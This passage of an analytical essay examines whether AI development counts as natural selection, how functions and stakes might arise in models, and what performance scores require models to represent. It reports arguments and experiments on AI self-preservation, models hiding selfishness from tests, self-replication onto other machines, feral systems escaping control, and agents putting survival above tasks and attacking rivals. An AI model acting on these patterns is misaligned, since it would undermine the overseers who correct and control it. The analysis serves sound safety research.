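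Another axis is how much a system's success depends on its own features, which is close to the substitution claim's first test. Being chosen as a checkpoint depends a fair amount on those features, but avoiding retirement depends little on them.

Boudry and Friederich give the most weight to foresight. Mutations occur whether or not they will help, but engineers choose changes they expect to work and then select among the results with a purpose. They think this purposeful selection matters more than the choice of changes, because whoever selects decides what counts as success even when variation is random. A population can meet Lewontin's conditions whether or not a breeder manages it.

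But developers' foresight has limits. Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder aims at a particular result, from unconscious selection, in which people favour the animals they like and change the breed without meaning to. Choosing checkpoints by a safety test is methodical selection. The GPT-4o update that flattered its users was closer to unconscious selection, since OpenAI rewarded approval and unintentionally encouraged flattery too.

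### From "selected" to "selected for persisting"

Hendrycks argues that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. He reasons that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that it may become a dominant force in AI development because competition between companies and between countries weakens safety measures. Even if some developers build altruistic agents, he argues, others will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them.

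In one of his examples, a company tells its agent never to break the law, while a less responsible company tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it does better whenever breaking the law is profitable. Other companies copy the more successful agent, and lawbreaking spreads even though no one deliberately selected for it.

This mechanism is plausible wherever the buyer sees the profit and someone else suffers the harm. But the selection in the example is for profit. Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it increases the spread of an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, and says this requires no selfish intent. His examples include an AI that takes a person's job. Under that definition, a pocket calculator that replaced a clerk would also be selfish. Such a broad definition makes the conclusion easy to reach but lends little support to his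 more alarming predictions, such as agents persuading their overseers never to switch them off.

Those predictions also require that a trait was selected because it made its owner persist, which doesn't follow from the fact that it was selected. Cocker spaniels have floppy ears because people find them cute, and the ears do nothing to help a spaniel fight for its life. Selection builds a drive to survive only if individuals that resist being ended leave more descendants because they resist. This is nearly always true of wild animals, since a dead animal has no more young.

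It is much less true of AI models, because developers have usually released a model's successor before retiring the model. A model that resisted retraining would be harder to improve, so lineages whose members are easy to correct and replace might do better. If so, selection among lineages would work against self-preservation in their members.

Another reason Hendrycks expects self-preservation is that an agent can achieve its goals only while it continues to function. If a task takes several days, an agent that avoids interruption will finish more often and score higher, so training could teach it to avoid being switched off mid-task. This could happen to a single agent with no rivals or descendants. The argument is a form of instrumental convergence, the idea that staying in operation is useful for almost any goal. Boudry and Friederich set such arguments aside, so their reply to Hendrycks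 does not rule out self-preserving AI in general.

### Domestication

They reply that AI development resembles domestication. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and by that test house cats are only partly domesticated because most choose their own mates. People fully control which AI systems get built, approved and released. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself and competing with other language models.

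According to Boudry and Friederich, Hendrycks moves between two meanings of "natural selection". He uses Lewontin's minimal definition to show that AI systems undergo natural selection, but his evidence that it produces selfishness comes from wild animals, which nobody selects. Dogs also meet Lewontin's conditions, but breeders often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, and many breeds became meek and obedient as a result.

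This objection succeeds against the general inference from selection to selfishness, but Boudry and Friederich make clear that it does not show that domesticated systems are safe. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing. Breeders have also produced dangers by accident. Without knowing the mechanism, they have often made potato varieties poisonous by reactivating a dormant gene. Boudry and Friederich compare AI developers, who poorly understand their models' inner workings, to early breeders.

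A capable agent might also work out what its developers are selecting for and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich answer that such an agent would already have to be selfish, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. They add that a Darwinian explanation would need selfishness to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. This is a good reply about the origin of selfishness, but if training produced some selfishness for other reasons, developers whose tests caught only the obvious cases would build the next generation from systems that hid it.

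Market competition need not favour dangerous products either. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed safety failures that led to costly settlements and contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. However, airline passengers have a strong reason to care about safety because a crash could kill them. In the simulation by Willis and colleagues, users copied selfish AI assistants whose harm fell on other people. Competition can therefore make AI safer only where buyers, regulators or courts make developers pay for the harm their systems cause.

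### Breeders and ecosystems

The evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026. The paper distinguishes breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria for fitness and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Tierra, an early artificial ecosystem, was a simulation in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. It produced parasites, and then parasites of parasites, though nobody had selected for either.

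Müller and colleagues accept that most AI development is breeding, but doubt that the comparison with farm animals is reassuring. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* explains that breeders selected animals for traits, such as milk yield, that do not affect people's ability to control them. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which gives people control over other species.

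In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. The example is weak, because skill at chess does not help a program deceive its operators or break into computers, whereas a general-purpose model may learn to do both. Still, Müller and colleagues give good reason to think only that selection for intelligence will increase a model's ability to escape. A tendency to escape needs a separate explanation.

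They also argue that no single breeder is in charge. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and even if its original developer selected for docility, later users may select for engagement, evasion of filters or skill at cyberattacks. Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding, as it was when thousands of farmers produced medieval crop varieties without a central plan. He adds that AI systems are less likely to converge on one selfish type when their breeders have so many different aims.

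That seems right where each person selects for a purpose, even a bad one. But scattered human choices could favour persistence itself if platforms delete every harmful model they detect and people keep copying whatever remains online. The models that last would then tend to be the ones that are hard to detect, whatever anyone wanted from them. Müller and colleagues warn more generally that imperfect control selects for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

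Boudry accepts the comparison with antibiotics for AI systems that have "gone feral", meaning that they reproduce outside human control. He thinks this will eventually happen to some systems, by accident or through malice, but expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software.

Müller and colleagues see the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards an ecosystem. It keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, and has a language model write a new version of it. The agents become better at coding, and hence at modifying themselves. Boudry objects that an agent's chances of being picked depend largely on its scores on two coding benchmarks, both chosen by people. Boudry has the better case on this example, because agents can get better at modifying themselves while people still decide what counts as success.

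A shorter version of Boudry's argument appeared in PNAS in July. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because developers will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour and so may miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry responded in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders had always worked this way, selecting dogs for thousands of years without knowing any genetics.

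The precedent does not remove the problem of rare failures. If a model fails dangerously in one conversation in a million, a test of 100,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it. Over 100 million conversations with users, the same model would fail about 100 times. A breeder's mistake also spreads more slowly than a developer's, because each dog can harm only the people near it.

A failure that never appears in testing cannot affect which model the developer chooses, so selection favours it only if it accompanies a trait that the tests reward. Müller and colleagues are therefore right that selection on behaviour is an unreliable safeguard, but its unreliability does not show that it rewards persistence.

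Their reply also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which the systems exploited security flaws to copy themselves onto other machines. Müller and colleagues do not attribute this ability to evolution, but they think it could allow an ecosystem to begin.

### Language models that reproduce

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) tested what would have to happen next. In the main experiments, each model has memorised a short program, which a sandbox prompts it to write out and then runs. The program creates a new network and trains it on the program's own text until the network can write it out too. Like DNA, the text is both the instructions for building the offspring and what the offspring inherits. The model chooses each byte of its output with some randomness, so it occasionally makes mistakes, which are the mutations.

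The simplest program was 1,791 bytes long and trained a network with about 1.2 million weights. In each of three generations, 14 or 15 of 20 offspring were exact copies, and every mutation was fatal because it broke the code. Hintze then used a version in which mutations could adjust settings, such as the network's width and learning rate, without breaking anything. The initial population of 100 networks had about 27,000 weights each and copied their programs exactly 5.5% of the time. Each network was allotted the same amount of computing and could use whatever remained after its own training to produce offspring. After 16 generations, the rate of exact copying was 92%, mostly because of two mutations.

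Nobody scored these models, so they succeeded only by leaving offspring that could themselves reproduce, which is selection for persistence in the full sense. An earlier trial showed that selection on a score can favour a trait that destroys the lineage. It scored models on how little computation they needed to replicate and chose parents in proportion to that score. A mutant that barely trained its network filled 99 of the 100 places in generation 17, but none of its offspring could reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation.

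Abilities that did not affect selection decayed. One lineage carried 100 facts, and at first the model could answer a question about each. After 300 generations, 26 of the lines stating these facts had mutated, and the model answered 84 of the questions. The substitution claim's fourth test would predict this decay for anything that a score leaves out.

Hintze also tried using the weights as the genome, with each model writing a program that copied its weights and changed a few at random. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out as damage accumulated, but twelve survived because a mutation had turned the instruction for changing the weights into a comment, which the computer ignores. These populations then copied their weights exactly, so they stopped evolving because selection had no variation to act on.

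Large models face a similar obstacle. Copying the weights file takes little computation but produces no variation. Hintze tested an alternative in which the parent generates text to train a new network. The parent was Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 0.6 billion weights, which he first fine-tuned to write out the program. After about two days on a rented high-end processor, its offspring copied the program well but had only about a third of the parent's advantage over guessing on a set of benchmarks. Training 100 better offspring would take a consumer graphics card about four and a half years. Models this small also could not write such a program for themselves, and the smallest that succeeded had 27 billion weights.

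Hintze concludes that large, capable models are not on a path to evolving in this way. This is convincing for weights but less so for agents, because an agent that copies itself to another machine can take its prompt and notes along. These can vary even if the weights never do, as prompts did in the simulated market. Hintze also did not test what he calls "Lamarckian self-modification", in which a model copies its weights and then fine-tunes the copy on data that it inherits and varies.

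### How far the Darwinian description fits

AI lineages can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they are far from the fully Darwinian corner of Godfrey-Smith's space. Some differences affect only how fast a lineage improves. According to *Task Ecologies*, borrowing between lineages, distillation and deliberate engineering can speed up the search without changing its target. The Darwinian description fails more seriously when the target changes, because the tasks change quickly, engineers change the objective, or a model's success depends heavily on which rivals it faces. *Task Ecologies* therefore describes its assumptions as more plausible for controlled populations of tiny models than for the commercial market.

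Companies change their targets, as OpenAI did when it promised to test for flattery, so a commercial lineage may spend too little time under any one pressure to become closely adapted to it. Describing the process as Darwinian also does not establish what the pressure favours. That depends on the score, and only examining the score can show whether it favours models of the world.

The effect of AI systems taking over more of the selecting is also undecided. Boudry and Friederich expect that advanced systems would direct their own evolution with foresight, so selection would still not be blind. But it would no longer be domestication, and a selector with foresight may not have human purposes. A model that chose its own successors might prefer those that resembled it, which would make resemblance to the selector an advantage in itself.

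Researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure when breeding has become an ecosystem. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes that risk assessments should examine how evolvable the whole system around a model is, as well as what the model can do. Without an agreed measure, experts can agree on how the Darwin Gödel Machine works and still disagree about how close it is to an ecosystem.

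## Whether being selected for performance gives a system anything at stake

Models have some of their abilities because those abilities scored well during developer selection, whether or not that process counts as natural selection. Philosophers disagree about whether such a history gives an ability a purpose, and whether a system with that ability can succeed or fail by any standard except its makers'. A system has something at stake in an outcome if the outcome helps or harms its own continuation. A bacterium therefore has a stake in finding sugar, whether or not it feels anything.

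### Two accounts of function

The heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. In *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) argue that a theory of function should account for both how a function helps explain why the part exists and how it sets a standard that the part can fail to meet.

Selected-effects accounts, which the philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed in the 1980s, use a part's history to explain both why it exists and how it can malfunction. On these accounts, a part's function is the effect for which selection favoured earlier copies of it. Hearts exist today because ancestral hearts pumped blood, and pumping is still the function of a diseased heart that cannot pump, because it shares that history.

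Millikan's version requires copying, but connections between neurons are not copied. The philosopher Justin Garson therefore widened the account to include things that outlast their rivals because of what they do. This risks including too much, since hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but nobody thinks their hardness is there to resist erosion. To exclude such cases, Garson requires the rivals to draw on a common resource, so that each affects how much the others can use.

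Organizational accounts instead base functions on a system's present organization. For Mossio and colleagues, a part has a function if it helps to maintain the system's organization, if that organization produces and maintains the part, and if the system makes several structures that contribute in different ways. A heart has a function because it circulates nutrients, the body keeps rebuilding it, and the body also makes lungs and kidneys. A candle flame keeps itself going by vaporising wax and drawing in oxygen, but its components have no functions because they all contribute to a single pattern. The standard of success comes from the system itself, because it must behave in certain ways or cease to exist.

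Mossio and colleagues object that a purely historical account of function does not show what a part does now. Defenders of the selected-effects account reply that we can tell a function from a lucky benefit only by its history. The dispute matters much more for AI models than for hearts, which have both the history and the present role.

### An ability to find errors in code

Suppose a language model writes programs during reinforcement learning and an automatic check runs them. Attempts pass more often when the model notices a mistake and fixes it, so training makes the model more likely to notice mistakes. The developer then builds the next version on this model because it scores well on coding tests.

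On a selected-effects account, the ability now has the function of finding errors. On Millikan's version, that function can come from the ability being copied into later models. On Garson's, it can also come from training itself, since possible answers compete for shares of a fixed total of probability, which is arguably a common resource. On either version, a model that overlooks a division by zero is malfunctioning, even if no user notices. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) defends this reading of training and compares weights that reduce prediction error with biological traits that raise fitness.

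A model is trained in stages that can reward different things. Early training rewards predicting the next piece of text, so a model succeeds by continuing a program as its author did, including the bugs that much published code contains. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) draws on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who recognises three processes that can set standards of success: natural selection, contribution to an individual's persistence, and learning from feedback. Prediction and later training on human ratings both involve feedback, but they can set conflicting standards for the same network. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) suggests how a later standard could replace an earlier one, using the example of Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy after children played with it and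 its makers started selling it as one.

A trait can have a function of this kind whether or not anyone wants the trait. Flattery spread through GPT-4o because users rated it highly, so its function was to win users' approval, even though OpenAI did not want flattery. In the simulated market that charged for tokens, by contrast, the wrong answers spread only because they were also cheap, so their wrongness was a by-product with no function.

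The conclusion about error detection is different under the organizational account. Mossio and colleagues apply their definition only to living things and leave artefacts for later work, but a model's error detection would fairly clearly not meet it. The model's weights stay the same whether or not it finds the error, so finding errors does not maintain it. Engineers and their computers, not the model's own activity, produced the ability and keep it available.

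Error detection can help keep an AI system running through a company, which uses customers' payments for that ability to run the servers. The company also hires the engineers, buys the electricity and trains the models. Error detection may therefore have an organizational function within the company, much as a milking machine does on a dairy farm. In that case, the company, rather than the AI system, stands to lose if the ability fails.

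Lineages are a harder case. *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions* (Saborido, Mossio and Moreno, 2011) extends the account to functions that reach from one generation to the next. A model that finds errors in the code used to train its successor contributes to its lineage in roughly this way. According to the technologist Eric Drexler's essay *The Resource Frame* (revised January 2026), AI systems increasingly help to design networks, generate training data and evaluate other systems. People still supply much of what a lineage needs, so a lineage fits the definition only in part, though it would fit better as models took over more of the work.

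### Why it might matter that others do the upkeep

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that goals come from self-manufacture. A cell's metabolism makes proteins and fats. The proteins fold correctly only in the cell's regulated interior, which depends on a membrane and transport proteins the cell makes. Because each process depends on the others, the cell has the goal of keeping itself going, which nobody gave it. An algorithm's goals, by contrast, come from the people who supply its instructions, data and objectives.

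Jaeger accepts that a program can simulate self-production but denies that the simulation would be alive. Engineers design computers to keep software separate from hardware, whereas a cell's genes code for the enzymes that read the genes. He also argues that a system without this organization cannot have general intelligence, and he lists common-sense knowledge among the abilities that algorithms cannot handle.

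That prediction now looks wrong. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024), which shares much of Jaeger's view of agency, reports that language models have passed common-sense tests designed to be especially hard for them. Self-manufacture may contribute something else, but systems can pass these tests without it.

Barandiaran and Almendros set three conditions for autonomous agency. An agent must produce or sustain itself as an individual, generate its own norms, and be the main source of its interactions with its surroundings. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three. Its metabolism keeps it distinct from the surrounding water and makes sugar good for it and poison bad, and it adjusts its movement accordingly. A language model depends on people to maintain it, gets its loss function from outside, and mostly reacts to prompts. Software that lets it plan and use tools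 brings it closer to meeting only the third condition.

Barandiaran and Almendros argue that models lack norms of their own, partly because a model can often find mistakes in an earlier answer when asked but never does so unprompted. They also note that developers now often build self-evaluation into reasoning models, which weakens this evidence. Such a model may correct a program halfway through writing it without being asked. But this does not show that the norm is the model's own, because training on a score could produce the same habit.

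Depending on outside help does not by itself show that a system has nothing at stake. A hospital patient on a ventilator depends on others for every breath and still has a life to lose. However, the patient's cells cannot pause as a stored model can, so the argument that a model has nothing at stake is stronger if it rests on the model's durability rather than its dependence on others.

Barandiaran and Almendros also allow that norms can arise above the level of metabolism. A person's habits sustain one another and form an identity, such as being a philosopher, that the person acts to preserve. In principle, this view allows software to have norms too, if its activity sustains itself.

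Boudry bases interests on replication rather than on metabolism. A moth with deceptive wing markings intends nothing, but the genes for the markings become more common when the deception works. That feedback makes the genes a "locus of interest". He argues that a deployed language model has no such locus, because its future propagation does not depend on how well it deceives anyone.

This seems too strong. Developers train and choose later models based partly on users' reactions, so a deceptive habit that users reward can become more common in later versions. By Boudry's own standard, the habit would then be in much the same position as the moth's genes, though the model that deceived the user would still gain nothing.

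Drexler argues that selection in machine learning acts on weights, network designs, training procedures and data, based on how well they serve a task. Evolution selects among whole organisms, each descended through an unbroken chain of physical copying, so no lineage could survive without self-preservation. An AI product may have no obvious self to preserve. It can combine dozens of models that each run briefly, and many copies can pool what they learn without any one of them needing to last.

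Models nevertheless sometimes talk and act as if they wanted to survive. Drexler attributes this partly to a "mimicry channel". Training text describes people who value their lives and pursue power, and models learn these patterns and reproduce them when the context prompts them to. This may explain some of what models say about their own retirement. Drexler expects such patterns to be easier to change than a drive that everything else evolved around.

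He limits the claim to what emerges by default. Reinforcement learning, imitation, deliberate design or a company's pursuit of profit could each still produce self-preserving behaviour. These exceptions matter for safety because a system imitating an attempt to avoid shutdown can do as much damage as one with something to lose.

### An inner test in place of death

A different tradition makes developer selection look closer to what happens in organisms. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued that evolution equips animals with "vicarious selectors", inner tests that partly stand in for natural selection by rejecting harmful actions before they kill the animal. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives the example of an animal that tastes a bitter berry and spits it out before it can be poisoned.

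Such tests build on one another. Pain makes an animal pull back from thorns, and an animal that recognises a thorn bush can avoid the pain. The tests are sometimes wrong, since some sweet fruit is poisonous, but natural selection removes animals whose tests are systematically wrong.

Heylighen applies the idea to machine learning, where developers use an algorithm to weaken unsuccessful responses during training instead of waiting for the market to eliminate a poor product. On this reading, a loss function replaces selection by user rejection, not selection by death. Heylighen concludes that language models have acquired preferences but no inherent values.

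Taste operates inside the animal whenever it eats, whereas a loss function belongs to the training software and is not used when the finished model answers a user. An ability that training leaves in the model, such as finding errors, is closer to taste than the loss function is. A model that drafts a program, finds a fault and rewrites the line has eliminated a bad action before any user could reject it.

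A bitter taste protects the animal that tastes it, whereas a model's error check protects the user's program and, less directly, the developer's income. The check may also help to preserve itself, because developers are likely to keep a model that checks its work well. None of this protects the model as an individual. A loss function can therefore act as a form of selection, and leave working checks inside a model, without giving the model a stake in passing them.

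The lack of a stake also affects how bad tests get corrected. An animal whose sense of taste often misleads it may die, which removes the faulty sense even if nobody understands the fault. A misleading performance score, however, stays in use until a developer notices the problem and decides to fix it.

### Agents that had to pay their way

Heylighen points out that if the electricity failed, an AI system would stop without trying to restore it. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) tried to build agents with a reason to act. They put six agents on the open internet. Each combined an existing language model with tools, a long-term memory and files describing itself, which it could rewrite. A timer woke the agents at intervals, and they had no assigned task. Every call to the language model used part of a budget, and the researchers counted an agent as dead when its budget ran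 out. The published results cover about twelve weeks, up to mid-June 2026.

The agents started with a fixed balance of $600, and none had earned enough to keep running when the money ran out. From 9 May, the researchers kept them running with an allowance of $15 a day. On day 85, an agent called sami made the first sale when a stranger bought a book of its essays for $5, enough to pay for eight hours at the allowance rate.

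The agents did adapt to some of their difficulties. Sami woke every five minutes through the night and spent most of its daily budget on waking and going back to sleep. After the researchers lengthened the interval, sami rewrote its self-description around a greeting to the next self that would wake. Mass posting got little response, so the agents tried more distinctive writing. After another agent, liv, ran a command with an access key from an unsolicited email before checking the sender, the agents began recording how much they trusted each contact. They also designed a procedure for agreeing that an agent's host machine had died before an encrypted copy could move elsewhere.

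It is hard to tell how much of this the budget caused. The agents' underlying software came with an instruction not to pursue self-preservation. In late April, the researchers removed that instruction and told the agents they were artificial life. The number of messages the agents sent unprompted then rose steeply. There was no comparison group without budgets, and the agents could find out about the experiment. Masumori and colleagues accept that they cannot separate the agents' own tendencies from the effect of the new description.

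Drexler's idea of mimicry would predict this sensitivity to wording. The idea also fits an earlier simulation by two of the same researchers, in which language-model agents facing scarcity sometimes put survival before their assigned tasks and even attacked competitors. Nobody had bred those models to survive, but they could have learned the behaviour from text about people.

The budget brings an agent closer to having something at stake. If an agent reviewed code for customers and paid its running costs from the fees, its ability to find errors would help maintain it. It would also partly produce its own memory and self-description. On the organizational account, error detection might then have a function for the agent itself, which it did not have for the ordinary chatbot.

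OpenLife tested how already trained models respond to the prospect of stopping, not what many generations of selection for survival would produce. The language models came from elsewhere, and an agent that ran out of money would have left its weights and memory files intact. The researchers had made death a rule, and when no agent could earn enough to survive, they relaxed it by giving agents an allowance. This removed most of the pressure to persist, since poor earners stayed in the population. Hintze's tiny self-replicating models, whose populations really could die out, are better evidence on the effects of selection for survival.

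Masumori and colleagues found that language models that competently solve problems given to them are much weaker at finding and solving the problems that would keep them running. This was partly because many websites require a phone number or a test designed to exclude machines. But we would also expect this gap if models become competent at the tasks they are scored on in training. Developers had trained these models mostly on tasks that someone else set, and giving the models something at stake afterwards did not supply the missing skill.

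### A world model without a stake

Having something at stake is separate from having a world model. *E. coli* can die by swimming the wrong way, yet it gets by with very little information about its surroundings. A self-driving car's software may model traffic in detail and still have nothing at stake on the road.

Even sceptics about AI agency allow that AI systems may model the world. Jaeger grants that algorithms can implement models of the physical world, though he thinks they always do so for someone else's purposes. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that if minds work by drawing inferences from representations, language models are models of the world. However, they deny that such models are autonomous agents.

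Page offers a reason to expect a closer connection between performance and having a stake. He suggests that inventing facts, exploiting flaws in a reward and obeying instructions hidden in other people's text may all come from lacking some of his six computations, such as rating things as good or bad for persistence. If so, a system without a stake should understand its situation worse in particular ways. OpenLife offers little support for this so far. Its agent liv trusted a stranger's email despite having a limited budget, although the agents became more careful afterwards.

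Stakes may still matter to what counts as a mistake. When a toad snaps at a pellet, a selected-effects theorist can say it has misrepresented the pellet as a fly, because the toad's visual states evolved by helping its ancestors catch flies. The same reasoning applies to a model that reports a bug in correct code, since training shaped its error detector to respond to real bugs. On an organizational account, the false report may be a mistake only by the user's standard. This disagreement bears on whether the model's internal states mean anything to the model. Even without deciding whether the model has anything at stake, researchers can test whether those states differ between faulty and correct code, follow how a program's variables change, and help with more than one task.

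Having something at stake does affect what a system needs to model. An animal must keep track of its own hunger, temperature and injuries because they affect its survival. A coding model may track code closely, but it has no need to track its power supply if the supply doesn't affect its score. One should therefore expect a model selected only for performance to know least about its own upkeep, unless its tasks or training text happen to cover it.

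## What a score requires a system to represent

A model selected for performance has to represent only the parts of the world that affect its score. Some scores favor a distorted representation over an accurate one, while under others a system provably cannot do well without representing certain facts accurately. The choice of score therefore determines whether developer selection can pass the second test of the substitution claim, which is that doing well depends on tracking the environment.

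### One task or many

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman argues that natural selection favours useful perceptions over accurate ones. *The Interface Theory of Perception* describes how Hoffman, Singh and Prakash tested this in simulated evolution. Some creatures perceived the true state of their world, and others perceived only how useful it was to them. The second kind outcompeted the first under a broad range of conditions.

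Suppose an animal does best with 50 units of salt on a scale of 0 to 100 and can perceive only two categories. An accurate animal that perceives "less than 50" and "more than 50" learns nothing useful, because each category contains as many good amounts as the other. An animal that perceives "close to 50" and "far from 50" can tell good amounts from bad ones, even though 25 and 75 look the same to it. Hoffman compares such perceptions to the icons on a computer's desktop, which help the user without resembling the circuits inside.

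Prakash and colleagues later proved that when the world has many states, the payoffs of a single task almost never preserve even the order of those states. For example, if ten amounts of salt were randomly assigned ten different payoffs, the chance that the payoff would rise with every increase in salt would be about one in 3.6 million. Real payoffs are not random, but they often don't rise steadily either, because too much salt, food or heat can harm an animal just as too little can.

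*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) points out that people's goals change while their perception mostly stays the same. A stick looks the same whether someone wants to burn it or use it as a weapon. In the paper's evolutionary simulations, each creature had to use one perceptual system for several tasks. As the number of independent tasks grew, the difference between useful and accurate perception disappeared.

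An example in the Psychonomic Society's *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?* shows why. In it, the amount that two animals need changes to 75. The animal that perceives "less than 50" and "more than 50" can adapt, but the other cannot, because it perceives the best amount and a very bad one as the same. It also cannot tell whether it needs more or less, an objection Anderson raised against Hoffman in 2015.

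Hoffman and Singh had conjectured in 2012 that adding tasks would not make perception more accurate, though they left the matter open until someone worked out the mathematics. Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, a paper from March 2026, did so. For any two states of the world, w₁ and w₂, the quantity that matters is

σ²(w₁, w₂) = E[(f(w₁) − f(w₂))²],

where f(w) is the value that a task assigns to a state, and the average runs over all the tasks, weighted by how often they arise and how much they matter. If σ² is zero, a system can merge the two states at no cost. If it is positive, merging them always costs something. Suppose 25 and 75 units are equally good nine days in ten, and on the tenth day their values differ by 1. Then σ² is 0.1, and an animal with room for another category gains by telling them apart.

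Hoffman's result covers the special case of a single task. Adding tasks can only add to the distinctions an ideal system must keep, but the system never has to represent the whole truth, because states that don't need to be distinguished for any task can stay merged. A system with too little capacity must also give up some distinctions that matter for its tasks. Dalla Riva gives the example of a bird of prey, which should see motion in fine detail even if it sees less of the texture of still objects.

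The argument depends on one perceptual system serving every task. A language model with frozen weights meets this condition because it uses the same weights for every prompt. If a developer instead fits separate weights for each task, the condition fails, and each set of weights can become as narrow as Hoffman's creatures.

### The price of merging two states

The same author's *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, from April 2026, applies this reasoning to language models. A task ecology is the range of tasks and contexts on which a system is scored, together with how often each occurs. During training, the contexts are stretches of text and the task is always to predict the next token.

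Let W be the state of the world that the text is about, C the context and Y the next token. An encoding p sorts the states into groups, and X = p(W) is the group that the current state falls into. Two states are in the same group if the model makes the same predictions for both. The lowest loss that any model with this encoding can reach is

L*(p) = H(Y | C, W) + I(Y; W | C, X).

The first term is the uncertainty about the next token that remains even when the true state is known, and no model can remove it. The second term, the penalty for merging, is how much learning the true state would reduce uncertainty about the next token for someone who already knew the context and the group. It is zero exactly when the encoding merges only states whose differences never affect the next token's probabilities in the training contexts.

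Suppose the character in a story is equally likely to be at home or away, and earlier sentences reveal which. The context is "The light in her window was". If she is at home, the next word is "on" with probability 0.9 and "off" with probability 0.1. If she is away, the probabilities are reversed. A model that keeps the two states apart has an average loss of 0.47 bits, the uncertainty of a 90/10 choice. A model that merges them can do no better than predict 50/50, which gives an average loss of 1 bit. Merging the states therefore raises the average loss by 0.53 bits.

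That is the penalty if every prediction involves such a context. If only 1% do and the two states make no difference to the rest, the average penalty falls to about 0.005 bits. If the context never occurs in training, the penalty is zero, however much the distinction matters to the people who later use the model.

Training then leaves the model's behaviour in that context undetermined. *Task Ecologies* proves that two models can have the same optimal training loss and disagree there. For example, one could predict that the light is on and the other that it is off. In an experiment with very small transformers (the type of network behind most language models), models trained on English, French and German predicted Italian and Finnish less well. They did even worse on the Voynich manuscript, a medieval text that nobody has deciphered. They also disagreed with one another more as the text became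 less familiar.

If a model's weights lack a distinction, users cannot supply it by changing the prompt, because a prompt only selects among the responses that the fixed weights can already produce. Asking the model to reason step by step can help it use only the distinctions that its weights preserve.

The theorem describes the lowest possible loss and does not guarantee that gradient descent will reach it. It also covers only part of what a world model requires, since a model could distinguish "at home" from "away" without representing how one changes into the other.

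### How rare distinctions disappear

The formula alone gives no reason to lose a rare distinction, since even a penalty of 0.005 bits is worth avoiding if avoiding it is free. A preference for simplicity changes this. *Task Ecologies* represents such a preference by adding a charge for each bit of information that the encoding carries about the world:

J(p) = L*(p) + β H(X).

Here H(X) is the entropy of the groups and β is the weight on each bit. Keeping two equally likely states apart takes one bit. When β is 0.01, a model should keep the two states in the story apart if doing so lowers its loss by more than 0.01 bits, which happens if the context makes up more than about 1.9% of the training predictions. If the context makes up only 1%, the model should merge them. As β rises, the distinctions that save the least loss per bit become worth dropping first.

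A distinction is more easily lost when the context where it matters is rare than when one of the states is rare. Suppose the context always occurs but the character is away only 1% of the time. Merging the states then worsens the score by just 0.025 bits, but keeping them apart also takes much less information, about 0.08 bits instead of 1. The distinction is worth keeping when the penalty per bit of information is below about 0.31, compared with 0.0053 for equally likely states in a context that occurs 1% of the time. Representing an unusual fact that often affects what comes next is therefore much more worthwhile than representing a common fact that hardly ever does.

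The paper compares this rule with exact calculations based on translations of Dante's *Commedia* and the *Communist Manifesto*, treating each language as a state of the world. As the penalty rose, the best encoding merged languages in the predicted order, with one exception in the *Manifesto*.

Real training does not minimise J. It is an open problem whether gradient descent prefers simple encodings strongly enough to behave as if it did, and a large network may have enough capacity to keep rare distinctions. A network under pressure to simplify may also store a weak distinction noisily instead of deleting it. The calculation is therefore better evidence of which distinctions are most likely to be lost than of which ones a particular model has lost.

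### Training contexts and tests that decide which models continue

*Task Ecologies* distinguishes two ecologies because developers do not choose models by training loss alone. The token ecology consists of the predictions a model trains on, and the evaluation ecology consists of the benchmarks, uses and user preferences that determine which lineages developers keep and build on.

Training on next-word prediction and scoring on a benchmark can reward different distinctions. Whether a mathematical proof is valid may barely affect the next word, since an invalid proof can read just like a valid one, but it decides the result of a mathematics test. A model could therefore predict text nearly perfectly without distinguishing valid proofs from invalid ones. Training also rewards a model for tracking an author's spelling habits, which may not affect its benchmark score.

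Developers can close such a gap by adding material from the evaluation ecology to training. If a share α of training comes from the new material, the separation between two states becomes

σ²(α) = (1 − α) σ²(old) + α σ²(new).

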